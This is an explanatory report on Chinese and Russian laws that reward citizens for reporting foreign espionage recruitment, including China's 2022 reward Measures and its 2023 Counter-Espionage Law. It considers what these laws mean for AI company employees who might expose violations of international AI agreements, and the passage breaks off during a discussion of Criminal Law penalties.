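# State rewards for reporting foreign espionage recruitment in China and Russia

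## Foreign reward offers and rewards for reporting them

A foreign reward offer is a public promise by one state to pay people in another state for information. A reporting reward is money, a certificate or lenient treatment that a state gives to people who report spying or attempts to recruit them as spies. China pays reporting rewards to ordinary citizens under national rules it issued in 2022. Russia relies more on leniency, and spares some offenders who come forward in time. Both countries also imprison people who pass information to foreign governments and, in some circumstances, to foreign non-governmental bodies.

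Someone with access to a secret can seek a foreign reward for revealing it or a domestic reward for reporting whoever is trying to buy it. Such secrets have traditionally concerned armies and weapons, but they may soon concern AI too. Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit how states develop the most powerful AI systems, and several of the proposals rely on AI company employees to expose violations. Whether Chinese or Russian employees would do so depends a good deal on laws designed for ordinary espionage.

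### How states invite foreigners to inform

Intelligence officers traditionally recruited informants privately, working on one chosen target for months, but agencies now advertise as well. On 14 June 2026 Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the island's top intelligence agency, opened a website where Chinese nationals can submit information about China. The bureau wants material on political, military, economic and social developments, and says it borrowed the idea from agencies in the United States, Britain and Israel, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's top intelligence agency launches PRC tip-off site* (2026). It cites the National Intelligence Work Act, which lets it enlist sources abroad, as its legal basis, as Parete notes in *Taiwan Launches Intelligence Portal Directed at Chinese*. The bureau told reporters that a growing number of people had been approaching Taiwanese agencies with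 information, but Associated Press' *Taiwan's spy agency launches webpage for Chinese nationals to report tips* (2026) gave no figures to support this claim.

Visitors to the site first see a one-minute AI-generated video about a Chinese civil servant whose colleagues disappear under investigation. "Ah, yet another person has been taken away," he says, then buys a phone and starts typing. The Straits Times' *Taiwan launches website for Chinese nationals to report intelligence* (2026) notes that China blocks the site. Focus Taiwan asked the bureau whether it had considered the risk to informants, who could face long prison sentences, but got no answer.

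The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had been doing much the same for longer. In October 2024 it posted instructions in Mandarin, Farsi and Korean for people who wanted to contact it, and in May 2025 it added videos in Chinese (Li, 2025, *State security ministry denounces CIA's recruitment of 'Chinese spies'*). The agency had appealed to Russians before that, and it cited its success in gaining Russian sources when it widened the campaign (Daily Sabah, *CIA releases Mandarin videos to lure Chinese officials into spying*). A further video, in February 2026, follows a fictional mid-level Chinese army officer who is sick of corrupt superiors and worried about his family. CBS News' *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers* reports a CIA official's claim that the earlier Mandarin videos had "reached millions of people and inspired new sources", but the agency would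 not give numbers. The official also argued that the CIA would not keep making the videos if they didn't work. That is some evidence, though an agency might also keep making them to unsettle Beijing.

Press accounts of the Taiwanese site and the CIA videos mention no sum. Both appeal to grievance and conscience. By contrast, the US State Department's Rewards for Justice programme offers millions of dollars for information on matters such as terrorism, election interference and state-backed hacking. In May 2026, another State Department programme, aimed at organised crime, offered up to $10 million for information that would help to seize money laundered for scam centres in Myanmar (Arab Times, *US offers up to $10 million reward targeting Myanmar-based scam networks*, 2026). Public offers of millions of dollars are therefore an ordinary part of American policy, though none has yet been directed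 at an AI laboratory.

China also makes public offers, though for much less money. In October 2025, police in the city of Xiamen published the names and photographs of 18 people whom they described as core members of a Taiwanese psychological warfare unit. The police promised 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, for clues that would help them arrest the 18, according to Focus Taiwan. A Taiwanese official replied that many of the photographs and details were wrong.

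### The agencies on the other side

China responds to these appeals through the Ministry of State Security (MSS), its civilian ministry for gathering intelligence abroad and catching spies at home. Citizens report suspected espionage to the ministry and its local bureaus, which Chinese law together calls the "state security organs". In June 2025 the ministry used its official social media account to ridicule the CIA's videos as clumsy "job ads" and an "amateurish gambit", as quoted in The Star's *Beijing calls CIA videos ‘absurd’ attempt to recruit spies* (2025). Chinese readers can also learn from such mockery that their government has seen the advertisement and is watching for people who respond to it.

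In Russia, by contrast, the Federal Security Service (FSB) handles domestic security and investigates treason, while separate agencies run most of the country's spying abroad. Russians report foreign recruiters to the FSB, which also investigates Russians who accept a recruiter's offer.

Foreign recruitment is already a concern for AI companies. Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that US officials believe the MSS recruited an executive at Megaspeed who had a relationship with the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. China has denied any espionage. Ma also cites workforce data on American AI companies, which show that Anthropic hired 33 people for counter-intelligence work in 2026, up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. These companies are defending trade secrets against foreign states, and their own staff are part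 of the risk. A Chinese or Russian company hiding an illegal project would face the same risk, but would have its government's security service to help it.

"Reporting" can mean either telling a foreign state about a broken agreement or telling the MSS or the FSB about a foreign recruiter. The first exposes a wrong, while the second identifies a person and doesn't concern the agreement. Whistleblowers normally report a wrong to an authority that can correct it. If the wrongdoer is their own government, or a company acting with its approval, the only authority both able and willing to act may be foreign. The foreign government then considers the employee a whistleblower for the same conduct that the home government considers spying.

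### Why AI agreements may depend on insiders

Suppose a group of states agreed not to train AI systems above a certain size without telling one another. A training run is the computation in which an AI model learns from data, and for the largest models it uses thousands of specialised chips for months. A state could cheat by doing a training run in secret, so the others would need a way to find out.

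*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of checking, each meant to give separate evidence of compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The technical layers are more precise, but according to the report, a determined state could probably get round them until much more research and engineering has been done. Satellite pictures can miss a buried or disguised data centre. The layers that rely on people need no new hardware. If an agreement came soon, an employee could therefore be the only source able to expose a well-hidden breach.

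Published lists of contributors to ordinary AI projects give a rough idea of how many employees would know if a state cheated. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The lists define contributors differently and leave out many people, such as those who build and maintain data centres. Who would know depends on how the state cheats. If it secretly uses a data centre that the other parties already know about, the project's researchers and engineers, the officials who ordered it, the staff who manage the computers, and whoever has to fool the monitoring equipment would know. If it builds a secret data centre, construction crews, guards, suppliers of chips and electricity, and people in finance and procurement would also know.

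Those numbers are less reassuring than they look, because a cheating government would staff a forbidden project differently from a commercial one. It could pick a small team, vet everyone and keep them under surveillance, and Baker and colleagues concede that this might defeat the human layers. They add that AI may shrink the workforce as models take over more of the engineering. A small team also leaves few suspects once a leak comes to light, so the people with the best evidence would tend to be the ones investigators could find fastest.

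Opinions differ somewhat on how well whistleblowing would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective", citing strong precedent and the wide range of claims that insiders can check. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. The notes to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), give two more reasons for optimism. People inside a secret project may be frightened of what they are building, and the possibility that one of them will talk may deter a government from cheating, even if no one ever comes forward.

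That deterrent effect, however, requires a government to believe that its employees might talk. Heavy penalties for talking, and rewards for colleagues who report it, weaken that belief. The treaty drafters' case for whistleblowers therefore depends partly on the criminal law of the countries they want to monitor.

Baker and colleagues describe a cooperative programme. The state under inspection would agree to send relevant employees on routine visits to an office controlled by the inspecting side, where they could compare their company's declarations with what they know. The two sides would agree beforehand on what employees may disclose, so that no one gives away a company's models or code. A government might accept this as legitimate, though it would never accept espionage. The inspecting side could run a programme without the other state's consent, but it would lose the regular private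 meetings and much of the protection they provide. A foreign reward offer published without the consent of the employee's government is a programme of this second kind and, whatever its sponsors call it, is in practice very close to intelligence work.

### Whether anyone pays for evidence of AI violations

As of early December 2026, no government is publicly offering money for evidence that someone has broken an AI agreement. The major powers also have no agreement in force that limits training runs, so such an offer would have nothing to enforce.

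The closest parallel is an American bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal exports, above all the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. An informant whose original information led to a fine would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, and officials would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) announced on 22 May that the Senate had passed the bill unanimously. In June, Kean (2026), a member of the House, proposed in *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* that the text be attached to a larger bill. The reward was still only a proposal at that point, and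 nobody had been paid under it.

According to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, foreigners could claim a reward under the House version if the fine exceeded $1 million. If the bill became law, an engineer in Shanghai who knew where a company's smuggled chips had come from might qualify. To earn $3 million, the engineer's report would have to lead to a collected fine of $10 million at the top reward rate, or $30 million at the bottom rate.

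The bill is modelled on the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. According to *Issue Brief* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank, that programme has helped to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. Despite this success, the design would not carry over easily to a treaty, because a fund financed by fines needs offenders whom the paying government can fine. The US government can collect from a smuggling firm with assets within its reach, but it cannot fine the Chinese or Russian state for training a forbidden model. A reward for proof of a treaty violation would have to come out of an ordinary budget, and officials would have to decide how much the proof was worth.

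### An engineer with three choices

Suppose such an agreement is in force, and an engineer at an AI company in China or Russia knows of an undeclared training run that breaks it. The engineer is a citizen of that country, and sees a foreign government's public offer of several million dollars for proof of this kind of breach. The engineer can respond in three ways.

The engineer can stay silent. The training run then continues, no one is paid, and the other parties to the agreement learn nothing from the engineer.

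If the engineer answers the offer, the foreign government will want evidence, since a large reward attracts people who make things up. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for allegations that someone can confirm independently. This makes sense for the payer, but it pushes the engineer towards handing over documents, logs or precise technical details, and the better the evidence, the more the act looks like ordinary espionage. The engineer also has to trust that the offer is genuine. In Russia it may not be, because FSB officers have posed as foreigners to catch people willing to help.

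The engineer can instead report the offer to the MSS or the FSB. In China this might earn a cash payment, which can exceed 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) under the 2022 rules. But reporting a public advertisement may tell the authorities little, because they can read it themselves, and the MSS was quoting from the CIA's within weeks. A report is valuable to them if it contains information they lack, such as a private message from a recruiter or the name of a colleague who has replied.

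Anyone who shares an office or a home with the engineer may notice an unexplained contact or a sudden interest in old files, and can also choose between staying silent and reporting it for a reward. The engineer has to guess what that person would do before deciding whether to answer the offer. An engineer who has answered can still go to the authorities afterwards, and the law in both countries allows some leniency for people who do.

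## China's 2022 rules paying citizens for tips

On 6 June 2022 the MSS issued the Measures on Rewards for Citizens Reporting Acts Endangering National Security (an approximate translation), which took effect the same day. The ministry already had a telephone line for informants, and some cities already paid for tips on their own terms. The Measures set the same conditions and payment scale for the whole country.

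### The hotline and Beijing's scheme

The state security bureau of Jilin, a north-eastern province, launched 12339, a national hotline for reporting suspected spies, in November 2015, on the anniversary of China's 2014 Counter-Espionage Law. Other provinces already had local lines. Global Voices' *A National Hotline Encourages Chinese to Report Suspected Spies* (2015) suggested that a national line could mean the central government was endorsing a countrywide witch hunt, but called it puzzling that a provincial bureau had made the announcement.

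On 10 April 2017, Beijing's state security bureau offered between 10,000 and 500,000 yuan for reports of espionage, depending on how useful they were, according to Made in China Journal's *Beijing Offers Rewards for Reporting Spies*. The top reward was nearly six times the city's average annual wage in 2015, which was 85,000 yuan according to Arab News' *Beijing offers big bucks for foreign spy tip-offs* (2017).

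Beijing's bureau received nearly 5,000 tips in the first year. They came from Chinese citizens and people living overseas, according to China Daily's *Cash rewards help combat espionage* (2018). Gan reports in *China offers $15,000 cash — or a ‘spiritual reward’ — for national security tip-offs* that Beijing rewarded people ranging from scientific researchers to cab drivers, but doesn't say how many. Some of the tips resembled what an AI researcher might report. In one example in Chinascope's *Beijing Public Security Bureau Claims 5,000 Spy Tip-Off Calls Received*, a former classmate from a foreign country tried to get confidential academic information. In another, someone attending a conference abroad was offered permanent residence in exchange for such information.

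In April 2018 the ministry added a website, in Chinese and English, that invited reports of conduct including bribing officials, inciting ethnic separatism and attempting to "overthrow the socialist system", as Hong Kong Free Press reported. Other cities set their own rewards. Putian, in the south-east, announced rewards of up to 50,000 yuan in 2020. Its first payment, of 10,000 yuan, went to a university student who had reported a "reactionary speech" on the internet, according to Sixth Tone's *China Offers Rewards Over $15,000 for National Security Tipoffs* (2022). Local schemes were therefore already paying for reports with no obvious connection to spying.

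### Making a report

CISTEC's *中国の改正「反スパイ法」に関する補足（その 2）* (2023), a briefing from a Japanese export-control organisation, contains a full translation of the Measures. Under Article 4, people can report by calling 12339, using the website, writing a letter or visiting a state security office. They can also report through another government body or their own employer.

Article 5 lets people report under their real names or anonymously, though the ministry encourages real names. An anonymous informant who wants a reward has to give the ministry something that identifies them as the person who made the report, but can still stay hidden from the person they reported.

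Article 6 requires officials, and anyone else who lawfully knows about a report, to keep the informant's identity secret unless the informant agrees to disclose it. Informants can ask for protection if the report puts them or their close relatives in physical danger. The ministry must provide protection even without a request if it thinks protection is necessary.

Reporting through an employer carries a risk, because the employer might delay or prefer to keep the problem internal. Article 22 holds employers responsible if harm results from their concealing a report or failing to pass it on promptly, or if they retaliate against an employee who went to the state security organs. It leaves the penalties to other laws. An AI company whose employee mentions a strange message from abroad therefore has a legal reason to forward the information, even if doing so brings investigators into its offices.

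### Which reports earn a reward

Article 8 sets three conditions, and a report has to meet all of them:

- It must identify a particular person or organisation, or give specific leads or facts about an act endangering national security.
- It must be new to the state security organs, or more specific and detailed than what they already have.
- The organs must confirm that it is true, and it must have helped to prevent, stop or punish the act.

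Under the second condition, a report of a public foreign reward offer would probably earn nothing. Under the third, someone who accurately reports a genuine recruiter may still get nothing if the information proves useless.

Article 9 excludes some people and reports. State security officers can't claim a reward, and neither can others whose legal duties cover such matters. It is unclear whether this rules out a company's own security manager. The wording seems to be aimed at officials, but separate rules from 2021 also require companies to report suspected spying. The ministry pays nothing if it can't identify or contact the informant, or if the offence it establishes differs from the one reported. It also doesn't pay twice for the same information. If investigators follow up a tip about one employee and discover three accomplices, the informant receives no extra reward for them.

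When several people separately report the same thing, Article 10 gives priority to the person whose report the state security organs registered first. Later informants could also qualify for a reward, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China offers public hefty cash reward for spy tip-offs* (2022). People who report jointly share one reward. The registration rule is another reason not to report through an employer, since a colleague who telephones directly may be registered first.

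Although the rules' title refers to "citizens", Article 23 also makes people from outside mainland China eligible for rewards. In Chinese administrative usage, this category normally includes residents of Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan as well as foreigners.

### Four levels of payment

The state security organs choose the level of reward after weighing what the investigation found, how harmful the act was and how much the report helped. They can give money or a certificate, which Chinese officials call a "spiritual reward", so a successful informant is not guaranteed cash.

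| What the report did | Payment under Article 12 |
|---|---|
| Played some part in preventing, stopping or punishing an act endangering national security | Up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) |
| Played an important part | 10,000 to 30,000 yuan |
| Played a major part against a serious act | 30,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Played an especially major part against a serious act | Above 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) |

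The lowest level has no minimum, and the highest has no stated maximum. An informant can receive more than 30,000 yuan only if the reported act is serious, however helpful the informant was. The Measures don't define "serious" or distinguish an "important" part from a "major" one, so an informant can't work out the payment in advance.

Gan recounts that after the announcement, some Chinese internet users joked that a traitor's value had fallen from 500,000 yuan in 2017 to 100,000 because there were now so many of them. The joke compares the maximum reward in Beijing in 2017 with the minimum for the top tier of the 2022 national rules. On paper, the ministry could still pay 500,000 yuan or more under the 2022 rules.

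### One tip, from call to payment

Suppose a stranger privately messages a data engineer at an AI company in Hangzhou and offers her $50,000 for records of a training run. She calls the ministry's 24-hour hotline, 12339, and gives her real name. According to 王 (2025), *发现危害国家安全的行为,立即打这个电话!*, a report for the state broadcaster CCTV, the ministry asks callers for who is involved, when and where it happened, and any telephone numbers or web addresses. She should also keep the messages as evidence.

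When an employee reports a stranger's recruitment offer, the state security organs accept the report and begin checking it if the matter falls within their jurisdiction. They may contact or meet her for more information. The confidentiality rules also apply to her, and the Ministry of State Security expects her to keep quiet about what she reported and anything she learned about its work. Even if the stranger is abroad and out of reach, the organs might decide that her report helped prevent harm, for example by leading them to another employee who had accepted the same offer.

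The Measures set no deadline for investigating a report. Under Article 13, the first time limit starts only when the state security organs have both verified the report and dealt with the offence. A bureau at city level or above then has 30 working days, about six weeks, to open the reward procedure. It has no deadline for deciding the level of reward, but must tell the informant within 10 working days of deciding. These time limits do little for an informant whose case drags on for years. The American bill on chip smuggling, by contrast, sets a deadline for opening an investigation.

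The informant then has six months to collect the reward, or can send someone else to collect it. Article 16 allows an extension in special circumstances, up to three years in total. If she misses the deadline without good reason, the ministry treats the reward as given up. The ministry can hold a ceremony for her only if she agrees. The state security organs pay the reward from their own budget.

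According to 王, the state security organs tell informants the result of a tip where it affects their personal interests and secrecy allows. An informant who hears nothing would have trouble telling whether the tip failed or the investigation is still running. The Measures provide no procedure for appealing against a refusal, though Article 20 makes officials liable if they withhold a deserved reward without good reason.

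### How many people the ministry has rewarded

On 1 November 2026 the ministry announced that it had commended and rewarded more than 800 people since 2019, according to *More than 800 people honored for reporting activities endangering national security* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. That is about 100 people a year in a country of 1.4 billion. The ministry also said that reports to the hotline had kept rising, but it published no total.

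The figure of 800 is similar to the sum of the ministry's yearly honours lists. The ministry honoured 76 people in 2020, according to Xinhua's *China awards citizens for helping safeguard national security* (2020), and 86 in spring 2024, according to Global Times' *China's state security authorities disclose 10 espionage cases uncovered by the public* (2024). Xinhua's *Over 90 citizens honored for contributions to China's national security* (2025) reports more than 90 the next year. The 800 may therefore be mainly people on these lists and leave out those who received smaller local payments, such as the student in Putian. If so, the total number of people paid is higher, perhaps much higher.

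The success rate of tips cannot be calculated, because the ministry has not published the number of tips nationwide or the number that earned a reward over the same years. Beijing's 5,000 tips cannot be compared with the 800 people, since the tips reached one city between April 2017 and April 2018, while the 800 come from the whole country and from 2019 onwards. Counts of tips and people also don't match, because one person can send many tips, several people can report the same spy, and a useful tip may earn nothing if someone else reported first. If Beijing alone drew thousands of tips in a year, the share that lead to national honours is probably far below the one in six that dividing 800 by 5,000 would give.

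The ministry rarely reveals how much it paid. Global Times gave a sum for only one of the ten cases the ministry publicised in April 2024. A man surnamed Chen received 100,000 yuan for reporting an acquaintance who was selling classified documents abroad. That amount is on the boundary between the third and fourth levels. Together with Putian's 10,000 yuan, it suggests that actual payments are well below the 500,000 yuan that made headlines in 2017. However, two published payments are weak evidence, and the ministry has good reason to publicise its larger ones.

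The honours lists also give some idea of who reports. Fishermen who pull foreign surveillance devices out of the sea appear repeatedly, as do people who notice strangers photographing military sites. But the 2020 list also included company employees and scholars, and the Xinhua report on the 2025 list mentions engineers and a scholar from Zhejiang who had identified a foreign organisation's illegal attempts to collect sensitive data. People in technical jobs therefore use the scheme too, though the ministry hasn't said how many.

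### The ministry's reasons and its critics

The ministry said in June 2022 that the Measures were meant to standardise rewards that had developed piecemeal, and to motivate the public at a time when foreign intelligence agencies were stepping up their activities and using more varied methods. Beijing's bureau had made a similar argument in 2017, saying that more people were crossing China's borders and that some individuals were selling out the national interest for private gain, according to Global Voices' *China's Latest Step to Root Out Foreign Spies* (2017). An ordinary person may see things that an intelligence service can't, and the foreign recruitment campaigns described earlier show that the threat is real.

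Critics think the scheme has more to do with controlling Chinese people than with catching foreign spies. In Radio Free Asia's *China sets up hotline with financial rewards for 'national security' tip-offs*, Chen Daoyin, a Chinese political scientist, said the aim was to get people to report each other and so secure the Communist Party's hold on power. He linked the timing to public resistance to Covid restrictions in Shanghai. Feng Chongyi, a scholar in Sydney whom China detained in 2017, saw a return towards totalitarian control. The ministry's best-known examples, which involve fishermen and photographed warships, look like counter-espionage, but Putian's payment for reporting a speech fits the critics' account better. The published cases can't show which purpose is the main one, because officials choose which cases to publicise.

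The breadth of "acts endangering national security" makes the criticism harder to dismiss. Sixth Tone reported that when the Measures came out, one user of Weibo, a Chinese social network, asked whether faking a Covid test would count. Suspicion also falls easily on people with foreign connections. An unofficial guide to spotting spies that circulated widely in China around 2017 listed foreign correspondents, staff of non-governmental organisations and people who had "studied abroad in many countries", according to Gan. The last description would fit many AI researchers. In August 2023, the US State Department said it was very concerned after the ministry used its new social media account to call for all of society to be mobilised against spying.

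The other worry is false accusations. Global Voices reported that in 2017, supporters of Beijing's scheme used the comments under an official video to accuse a law professor, an economist and other public intellectuals of being American spies, and that critics replied that the Cultural Revolution, the period of political violence from 1966 to 1976, had begun with people denouncing one another. Nationalists still call liberal commentators "walking 500k", meaning that anyone who turns one in could earn 500,000 yuan.

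The Measures do contain some protection against this. The ministry pays only after it has confirmed a report, so an invented accusation shouldn't earn anything. Article 21 also makes informants liable for four kinds of misconduct:

- fabricating facts in order to frame someone;
- cheating to obtain a reward;
- reporting maliciously, or using a report to cause trouble and disrupt the organs' work;
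- leaking secrets learned through reporting, where harm results.

In such a case, the ministry must cancel the reward or take back any money already paid, and the informant may face prosecution. Guiyang Daily (2022) lists six kinds of misconduct for which officials are also liable, including faking reports to collect the money and giving inside information to an outsider who then claims the reward.

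These rules deter deliberate lies better than careless suspicion. Someone who honestly but wrongly believes that a colleague is a spy loses nothing by calling. Beijing's earlier scheme had much the same effect, since it fined people for malicious reports but tolerated some unfounded ones, as the Indian outlet Udayavani noted. Few people would risk calling if honest mistakes were punished. But a person wrongly reported may be investigated, and none of the 24 articles provides for compensation or even an apology. The state security organs verify the reports themselves, and no outside body checks their conclusions.

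### What a colleague could receive for reporting the engineer

If a colleague of the engineer from the previous section notices something odd and calls the 12339 hotline, the colleague's payment depends on how far the engineer has gone in responding to the foreign offer.

If the engineer has only read the advertisement, the state security organs will probably find no act to prevent or punish, so the colleague will get no reward. The colleague should not face a penalty either if the report was honest.

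If the engineer has written to the foreign government but sent no evidence, the colleague's report could meet all three conditions, because it names a person, is probably new to the ministry, and may stop the evidence from leaving. The ministry would then have to decide whether the act was serious. If it decided the act was not serious, the colleague could receive at most 30,000 yuan, about $4,200.

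If the engineer has instead copied technical records of the secret training run and is about to hand them over, a government that had hidden the run from its treaty partners would very likely regard this as serious. The colleague could then expect between 30,000 and 100,000 yuan, or possibly more. The 100,000 yuan paid to Chen is the closest published guide, because he also exposed someone he knew who was passing secret documents abroad.

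A foreign reward of $3 million would be more than 200 times as large as Chen's. But the colleague may have no proof to sell, and would then have to choose between a modest reward for reporting and silence. Staying silent is risky because Chinese law requires people who discover espionage to report it promptly. If someone else has the same suspicion, the first person to be registered has the better claim to the reward, which is a reason to call before being sure.

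## China's 2023 Counter-Espionage Law and the crimes behind it

The engineer's colleague has a duty to report under the Counter-Espionage Law, China's main statute on catching spies. China's legislature passed the law in 2014 and revised it on 26 April 2023, and the revision took effect on 1 July 2023. The law defines acts of espionage, gives the state security organs their powers, and sets fines and short periods of detention. A separate statute, the Criminal Law, sets the long prison sentences and the death penalty, but it covers fewer kinds of spying. Someone who answers a foreign reward offer can therefore commit an act of espionage under the Counter-Espionage Law without committing a crime.

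### Why the legislature widened the definition

In August 2022, the bill reached the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which passes most Chinese laws. Its drafters argued that spying now involved more kinds of people, fields and targets, and that spies hid their methods better. Official reports to the legislature show that the drafters called the old definition of an act of espionage unclear in August 2022, but by April 2023 the committee in charge was calling it too narrow. The final text widens the definition more than it clarifies it.

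The April report lists four additions: cyber-espionage, going over to a spy organisation, spying on a third country from China, and a "moderate" expansion of the material the law protects. An earlier draft counted it as espionage to give a spy organisation information about security flaws in critical computer systems, but the final version instead lists attacks, intrusions and sabotage. Some members thought helping a spy was less serious than spying, so the drafters moved helping a spy from the definition of espionage to the chapter on penalties. They also adjusted the fines for minor offences at the request of local governments, experts and members of the public.

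### The six kinds of espionage in Article 4

The official English version, NPC Standing Committee's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), lists six kinds of conduct. In simpler words, they are:

1. activities endangering China's national security that a spy organisation or its agent carries out, instigates or funds, or that anyone else carries out in collusion with them;
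2. joining a spy organisation, accepting a task from it or its agent, or seeking to align with either;
3. stealing, spying out, buying or illegally providing protected material, or turning a state official against China, where the foreign party involved is not a spy organisation;
4. cyberattacks on state bodies, organisations that handle secrets, or critical information infrastructure, where a spy organisation is involved;
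5. pointing out targets to an enemy;
6. "other espionage activities", which the law does not describe.

The law also applies to spy organisations that use Chinese citizens or territory against a third country, if this endangers China's security.

Under implementing rules from 2017, the MSS decides which groups count as spy organisations and who counts as an agent. The rules define an agent as someone whom a spy organisation or its members direct, commission or fund to endanger China's security, or to get others to do so. They don't require the ministry to publish a list. The government wrote the rules for the 2014 law and they cite its article numbers, so it is uncertain how closely officials follow them now. They are still the best guide to several terms that the revised law leaves undefined.

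"Seeking to align with" is the law firm Pillsbury's (2023) translation of *tóukào* (投靠), which means going over to someone for support or protection. The official English version has "surrendering to", which suggests defeat more than volunteering. Neither translation is perfect. *Tóukào* doesn't require a secret document, payment or assigned task, so an unsolicited email offering to work for the CIA could be enough. The 2014 law covered people who joined a spy organisation or accepted its tasks, and the new wording lets officers act against a volunteer earlier. It is unclear how much contact is needed, though only asking how a reward programme works would probably not count.

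### "National security and interests"

The 2014 law protected state secrets and intelligence from foreign organisations. The revised Article 4 adds, in the official English translation, "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests". The Chinese phrase, *guójiā ānquán hé lìyì* (国家安全和利益), has "and" instead of "or". The law firm Pillsbury leaves out "interests" in its list of the six kinds of espionage, but includes it in the summary on the same page.

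The law is broader than that list suggests. A company's training records may have no obvious military use, but officials could argue that China has an interest in staying ahead in AI, or in its reputation for keeping agreements. The law defines neither "security" nor "interests". If "and" is read strictly, a document must bear on both security and interests, whereas "or" would require only one. The official translators evidently did not read it strictly, but only the Chinese text has legal force.

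Article 4 covers information related to national security only when someone steals, spies out, buys or illegally provides it and a foreign party is involved. Some accounts make the revision sound broader, including Chen's Reuters report *China approves wide-ranging expansion of counter-espionage law*, which described it as banning the transfer of any information related to national security.

### Reporting duties and powers of inspection

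Article 16 requires both individuals and organisations to report espionage. The law sets no penalty for an individual who merely stays silent. But under Article 60, a person who knows of someone's spying crime and refuses to give information when officers ask can be detained for up to 10 days and fined up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,200), or prosecuted in a serious case. A colleague who only suspects someone of spying therefore runs little legal risk under this law until officers question them. Knowingly helping or sheltering a spy carries the same administrative penalties as spying. Employers have additional duties to prevent spying.

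Article 9 of the 2023 law extends rewards to people who report espionage. The 2014 version offered them only for major contributions to counter-espionage. CISTEC notes that the legislature added the reference to reporting at the third and last reading. By then the MSS had been paying for tips under its 2022 Measures for almost a year.

Article 25 lets officers examine the electronic devices, programs and tools of "relevant" individuals and organisations. They need approval from the head of a state security organ at city level or above, and must show their work certificates. The owner need not be a suspect, whereas Article 28 allows searches of people, belongings and premises only where officers suspect a link to espionage. Neither article requires a court order. If an inspection under Article 25 reveals a danger to national security, the officers order the owner to fix it, and they can seize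 the device if the owner refuses or the danger remains.

Other articles let officers obtain company data, look into a suspect's finances and freeze property they suspect is being used for espionage. They can question a person for up to eight hours, or 24 in complex cases, and can bar a suspect from leaving the country. People must answer truthfully when officers investigate espionage. The law also sets some limits, which the law firm Allen & Overy describes as balancing language in *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage law* (2023). For instance, at least two officers must be present at a search or seizure, and they must record it on video. But approval for a search comes from within the organisation that wants to carry it out.

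### Penalties for spying that is not a crime

Under Article 54, an individual whose espionage is not serious enough to be a crime can be given a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and can be fined as well or instead. The fine is up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000), or one to five times the person's gain if they gained at least that much. An organisation can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, or one to five times its gain if it gained more than that, and regulators can suspend its business or revoke its licences.

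Suppose the engineer received an advance of 400,000 yuan, about $56,000. The fine could be from 400,000 to 2 million yuan, and the state would also confiscate the advance. A payment of that size would probably lead to a criminal investigation. The state security organs impose the detention or fine themselves and open a criminal case if they suspect a crime, a dual role that the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun describes in *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*. The engineer can ask for a review of an administrative penalty within 60 days and then sue in court.

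Article 64 requires the state security organs to recover everything that the offender, close relatives or other people connected with the case received from a spy organisation or its agent because of the espionage. The article makes no exception for innocent recipients, so the organs would also have to recover a payment to the engineer's spouse or parents, even if the relatives did not know where it came from.

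As worded, Article 64 covers only benefits from spy organisations and their agents. A reward from a foreign ministry or a treaty body would fall outside it unless the MSS decided that the payer was an agent. Even then, the recipient would rarely keep the money, because Article 63 lets officials confiscate illegal gains and any income from them, and does not specify who must have paid them. A criminal court can also confiscate the offender's other property.

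### Leniency for offenders who come forward

Article 55 sets the terms of leniency for someone who has already answered a recruitment offer. A person who has committed espionage *may* receive a lighter punishment, a reduced one or none at all if they surrender voluntarily or give useful help ("meritorious performance" in Chinese law). If the help is of major value, the person is also to receive a reward.

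Under the 2017 rules, meritorious performance includes truthfully exposing other offenders, providing important leads or evidence that stop an act endangering national security, and helping to capture a suspect. To count as major, the help must be especially important to state security work. An engineer who knows that two colleagues also replied to the foreign government can therefore improve their own position by naming them. This means state security organs can use one discovered informant to find others, and each informant is at risk from any other who knows about them.

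A second rule applies to people who were coerced or tricked into joining a spy organisation or hostile organisation while abroad. They may avoid legal consequences if they promptly report it to a Chinese embassy, or to the state security organs after returning home, and show remorse. An engineer in Hangzhou who chose to answer an advertisement could not use this rule, but could still surrender under the general one.

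Both rules leave the decision to officials. Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the MSS publicised the case of a defence researcher who had disclosed project details to a foreign company but escaped liability by reporting himself. Article 55 does not guarantee others the same treatment, and it sets no deadline for surrendering.

### The crimes that carry long sentences

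Three articles matter most in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), which reproduces the NPC's English translation.

Article 110 punishes people who endanger national security by joining a spy organisation, accepting a mission from it or its agent, or pointing out bombing targets to an enemy. The sentence is 10 years to life, or three to 10 years in less serious cases. In 2023 the legislature added seeking to align with a spy organisation to the Counter-Espionage Law, but not to Article 110. A volunteer who never hears back from the agency may therefore face only the 15 days' detention and the fine. Prosecutors could still argue that the volunteer was preparing a crime, which Chinese criminal law also punishes.

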